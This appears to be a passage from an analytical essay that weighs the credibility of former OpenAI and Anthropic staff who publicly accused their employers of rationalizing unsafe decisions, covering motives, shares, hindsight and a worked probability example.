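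Only a witness who was present when the executives made their decisions could have seen rationalization directly. Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, so he saw more of their decision-making than most. Sutskever and Murati were senior enough to have seen a great deal, but in court they have spoken mainly about Altman's honesty, not about whether he used safety as an excuse.

Some charges can be checked without inside access. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its former safety researcher Steven Adler said he was happy overall to see the update, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Obsolete, he pointed out that it had dropped a promise to test models after giving them extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Anyone can compare the two versions to see whether the promise was dropped, so it hardly matters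 whether Adler had a grudge.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus (2026) argued that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of his claims, but that others were outside his expertise. Marcus thought Coxon could probably describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly believed. Coxon was giving evidence about his colleagues when he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His three years of training models may not help much in judging whether they are right.

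### Earlier beliefs and hindsight

Many of the accusers worked on safety or governance, jobs that attract people who already think AI could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI. Taking chips away from safety research to launch a product looks reckless to someone who believes that, but someone who expects AGI in 2070 could see the same launch as a company looking after its customers.

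Complaints that don't depend on such a forecast are therefore easier to assess. Caitlin Kalinowski, who was responsible for hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, were lines that deserved more deliberation, according to *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador. People can agree with her without expecting AGI. But she was accusing OpenAI of haste rather than self-deception.

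Hindsight is harder to correct for. Once people know how something turned out, earlier events tend to look like warnings. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis and that "in retrospect, I should have just done it". His description of the 2022 plan for regulation also came two years later, when he already felt that OpenAI had betrayed it. He may remember both accurately, but an email from 2022 would be better evidence. Hindsight is less likely to have shaped Leike's posts because he wrote them within days of leaving.

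Kokotajlo, however, said he didn't regret joining OpenAI, had learned useful things there and had probably made a positive difference. This makes him sound less like someone rewriting the past to suit his resignation, although people also like to believe that they made a positive difference.

### Rival employers and publicity

Benjamin Mann was among the OpenAI staff who left to start Anthropic. He later said on a podcast that they had felt safety was not the priority at OpenAI when it mattered, El Observador reports. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company, so he had a commercial reason to say this. Markov was also working at Anthropic when he called OpenAI's Charter a smoke screen.

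But the belief may have led to the job. People who think OpenAI is careless will naturally look for work at a company they think is careful, as Coxon did. Someone's new employer is therefore weak evidence of bias unless we know what she thought before the offer.

A new job also gives people a reason to keep quiet about the company they have joined. Of the eleven public complaints that El Observador lists before Coxon's, only Sharma's came from inside Anthropic. This may be because Anthropic is better run than OpenAI. But Anthropic is also younger, and potential critics may have been waiting until they could sell their shares.

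Accusers can also gain from publicity. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups among the rewards for speaking out, though it adds that these don't invalidate the warnings. Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count 28 times as many as Leike's. Coxon could hardly have planned on that, since no earlier resignation had drawn nearly as many. The attention is more likely to have affected what he said afterwards than his decision to quit.

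### Coxon's shares and second thoughts

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned on 8 September 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that staff had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, so he left with none. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

He could have kept some shares and made the same accusations if he had waited until early November. Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November, and Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. His timing is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether his accusations are correct.

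Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and whose equity had presumably vested. They gave up less by leaving, but they also knew their employers better. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he knew OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years, much better.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. The political scientist Rob Reich asked him about them at Stanford University on 9 November, and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports the exchange. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon said. He claimed he would donate it if he thought this would change anything. When Reich suggested that giving it away might make him more credible, Coxon agreed, but said Reich could also stop asking the question. Reich called this a dodge, and Coxon said, "Yeah."

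After people ridiculed him on social media, he pledged the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He hasn't named the organisations or said what the shares are worth.

The shares embarrassed him, but they don't weaken his testimony much. They will be worth more if OpenAI grows quickly, yet he has called the company irresponsible and asked politicians to slow it down, which goes against his own financial interest. His attack on Anthropic doesn't seem meant to help OpenAI, its main rival, because he attacked both companies and was less flattering about OpenAI's staff.

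His remark that a donation wouldn't change anything is more revealing, because that belief is convenient for someone who wants to keep the money. When keeping it became embarrassing, he gave it up within days, and he is unlikely to have learned anything in that time about how much good a donation would do. This looks like a small rationalization of his own, except that he had already told Reich his real reason.

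At Stanford he also said, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." He wasn't convinced that he would have had less impact by staying to do safety research, and he thought he might even go back. He was questioning where he could do the most good, not retracting his view of the companies, and his doubts suggest that he wasn't working very hard to justify his resignation. But if he did go back, he would need the belief that Turner attacked, that people with good values do more good inside the companies.

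Ten days later Coxon told AFP, in an article carried by The Standard, that he would ideally do safety research but that "there's not enough time for that". He now thought only political action would slow the companies down. At Stanford he had described himself as confused about the whole situation, and his statements that month fit that description, so he seems more reliable on what he saw than on what anyone should do about it.

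His accusations also became harsher after he left. In September he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. In November, after two months without inside access, he said that frontier developers want to go as fast as possible and "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave en masse, according to NDTV. That is an accusation of bad faith. He might have inferred it from public events, or he might have known it all along and become less cautious. He did say that the companies behave this way "as financial entities", so he may have been describing their incentives rather than their leaders' beliefs. His September statements are better evidence of what he saw at work.

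Some attacks on Coxon were false. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, wrote that people had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone else had called Coxon an entry-level employee, which Marcus found absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

### Colleagues who stayed

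If people who leave want to justify leaving, people who stay want to justify staying. Where they agree, neither bias is a good explanation.

The witnesses agreed on a good deal in September. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who raised the alarm within about three days. Six of the nine still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to paddo, colleagues called Coxon's thread "broadly accurate". Some may have taken a risk by saying so, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wondered whether his post would get him into more trouble.

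The people who replied to Coxon chose to do so, and colleagues who thought he was talking nonsense may have decided not to argue in public. Still, people with shares to lose support his claim that many people building AI think it could kill everyone, though there is less support for his claim that the companies are irresponsible. Stanciuc notes that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, not fake. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but to disagree about whether a competitor's speed is a good enough reason to continue.

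Very few people appear to have followed Coxon out. Anthropic reported 1% "regrettable attrition", meaning departures it would have liked to prevent, for the year to September in the documents for its share sale, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026). Anthropic credits its culture. If the figure is right, employees may have stayed because they were content, or because they knew that a very large share sale was coming. Anthropic also decided which departures counted as regrettable. The figure for the following year, when more employees can afford to leave, will be more informative.

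### People who left without accusing anyone

John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, and six months later he joined Thinking Machines, a start-up Murati founded. He is not among the eleven people El Observador lists as having left with a public complaint. He went from one frontier developer to another, so he evidently hadn't decided that nobody should build powerful AI. He may have thought Anthropic was more careful or just wanted a different job.

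Miles Brundage gave mixed reasons for leaving OpenAI that October after more than six years. He cited the limits on publishing, and Obsolete quotes him as saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He also disagreed with Altman over China, and warned that a "zero-sum mentality" would make companies more likely to cut corners on safety. These are serious criticisms, but an industry could be unready for AGI without anyone in it reasoning dishonestly.

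Richard Ngo, who did alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in November 2024. El Observador reports that he found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He was mostly doubting the effects of his own work, but El Observador still includes his statement among its eleven complaints. It leaves out Brundage, who had said something at least as critical, so the number of accusers depends a lot on who compiles the list.

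Employees who leave politely may still be unhappy with the company. When Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, he didn't mention safety as his reason. Murati thanked Altman when she resigned that September and said she wanted time for her own exploration. In 2026, both gave testimony in Musk's lawsuit that was very damaging to Altman, although neither is known to have accused OpenAI of rationalizing.

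### How much three accusations prove

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the people who say nothing. Suppose 14 people leave a company and three of them accuse it of rationalizing. Before hearing them, an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the company rationalizes. If it does, each person who leaves has a 30% chance of making the accusation. If it doesn't, the chance is still 20%, because some people will have grievances or make gloomier forecasts than their bosses.

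First suppose that all 14 were free to speak and decided independently.

1. Each accusation multiplies the odds that the company rationalizes by 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. Three accusations multiply them by 1.5³ = 3.375.
2. Each silence multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875. Eleven silences multiply them by 0.875¹¹, or about 0.23.
3. The odds started at 1 to 1, so they are now 3.375 × 0.23, or about 0.78 to 1. This is a probability of 44%.

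The three accusations have made the outsider slightly less suspicious. On these assumptions she should expect 4.2 accusations from a company that rationalizes and 2.8 from one that doesn't, and three is closer to 2.8.

If contracts had barred the other 11 from speaking, regardless of what they thought, their silence would not be evidence either way, and she would leave out the second step. The odds would then be 3.375 to 1, and the probability would rise to 77%.

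OpenAI was closer to the second case before May 2024, when it began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. But people who are legally free to speak may still keep quiet because they own shares or want another job in the industry, and silence is good evidence only if people with a complaint usually make it. If the chances of an accusation were only 3% and 2% instead of 30% and 20%, each accusation would still multiply the odds by 1.5, but each silence would barely change them. The outsider would end at 75% even though all 14 were free to speak.

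The 77% figure also depends on the three accusers having reached their views separately. If the second and third believed what the first had told them, and would have done so whatever the company was like, their accusations add no evidence and the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60%. In a milder case, hearing the first accuser might raise the other two's chances of accusing the company to 0.6 if it rationalizes and 0.55 if it doesn't. Each of their accusations would then multiply the odds by only about 1.09, bringing the probability to 64%.

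| The other 11 | The three accusers | Probability that the company rationalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | Independent | 44% |
| Barred from speaking | Independent | 77% |
| Barred from speaking | The first partly persuades the other two | 64% |
| Barred from speaking | The other two repeat the first | 60% |

OpenAI's accusers were not fully independent of one another. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated, but he and Saunders wrote to California's leaders together, and both signed the 2025 court brief with ten others. Gretchen Krueger left OpenAI on 14 May 2024, three days before Leike posted his reasons, so his posts can't have prompted her to leave. But she said publicly that she shared other people's concerns and had her own.

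If Kokotajlo persuaded others that OpenAI was irresponsible, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently. Their statements should count in full if he only gave them the courage to say what they had already concluded. A joint letter looks the same in both cases, so what the signatories wrote to friends before they saw it would be better evidence.

### Critics of the whole group

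Many critics think the former employees and their employers both exaggerate what AI can do. In 2024 Ng, Li and LeCun argued that AI could help with what they considered the real threats to humanity, such as climate change and pandemics. Goldman reports that they also objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and heavily emphasizes extinction risk from AI. The critics feared that its concerns would lead to laws that stifled innovation. Groups with ties to the movement fund many researchers in the field.

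If many of the accusers learned to fear AI from the same movement, they are less independent than they look, even if they have never met. But this background can't easily explain why they fell out with their employers, because some of the employers share it. Freedom Bunker reports that Dario Amodei discovered effective altruism through a charity evaluator and that his pledge to give away most of his founding shares traces to the movement, though he says he doesn't consider himself an effective altruist. People with similar ideas have founded, worked for and resigned from AI companies. The critics had interests too, since LeCun was then chief scientist at Meta, which was also building large models.

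Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* disputes that people who build AI are experts on whether it will end humanity. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers are more alike than they appear, because both say the technology is immensely powerful. It also argues that technology companies spent years promoting the myth that brilliant men create things nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves.

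This is also a charge of self-deception, and it applies to Coxon as well as his former bosses. It has some force, since it must be flattering to think that one's work could decide the fate of humanity. But, as with Kokotajlo's argument about incentives, a motive for believing something doesn't make it false, and critics need evidence about AI to show that it isn't that dangerous.

Percentages like Hubinger's are easier to challenge. Big Technology calls them guesswork that only seems mathematical. Stanciuc makes a similar point and adds that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading for that kind of AI. Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI and Campbell's account of the GPT-4 release in India don't depend on these estimates.

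Even if the critics are right that AGI is decades away, the companies could still be rationalizing. There would be no urgent need for a careful company to reach AGI first, and a company that cites such a need as its reason for hurrying would have a worse argument than Coxon or Kokotajlo supposed.
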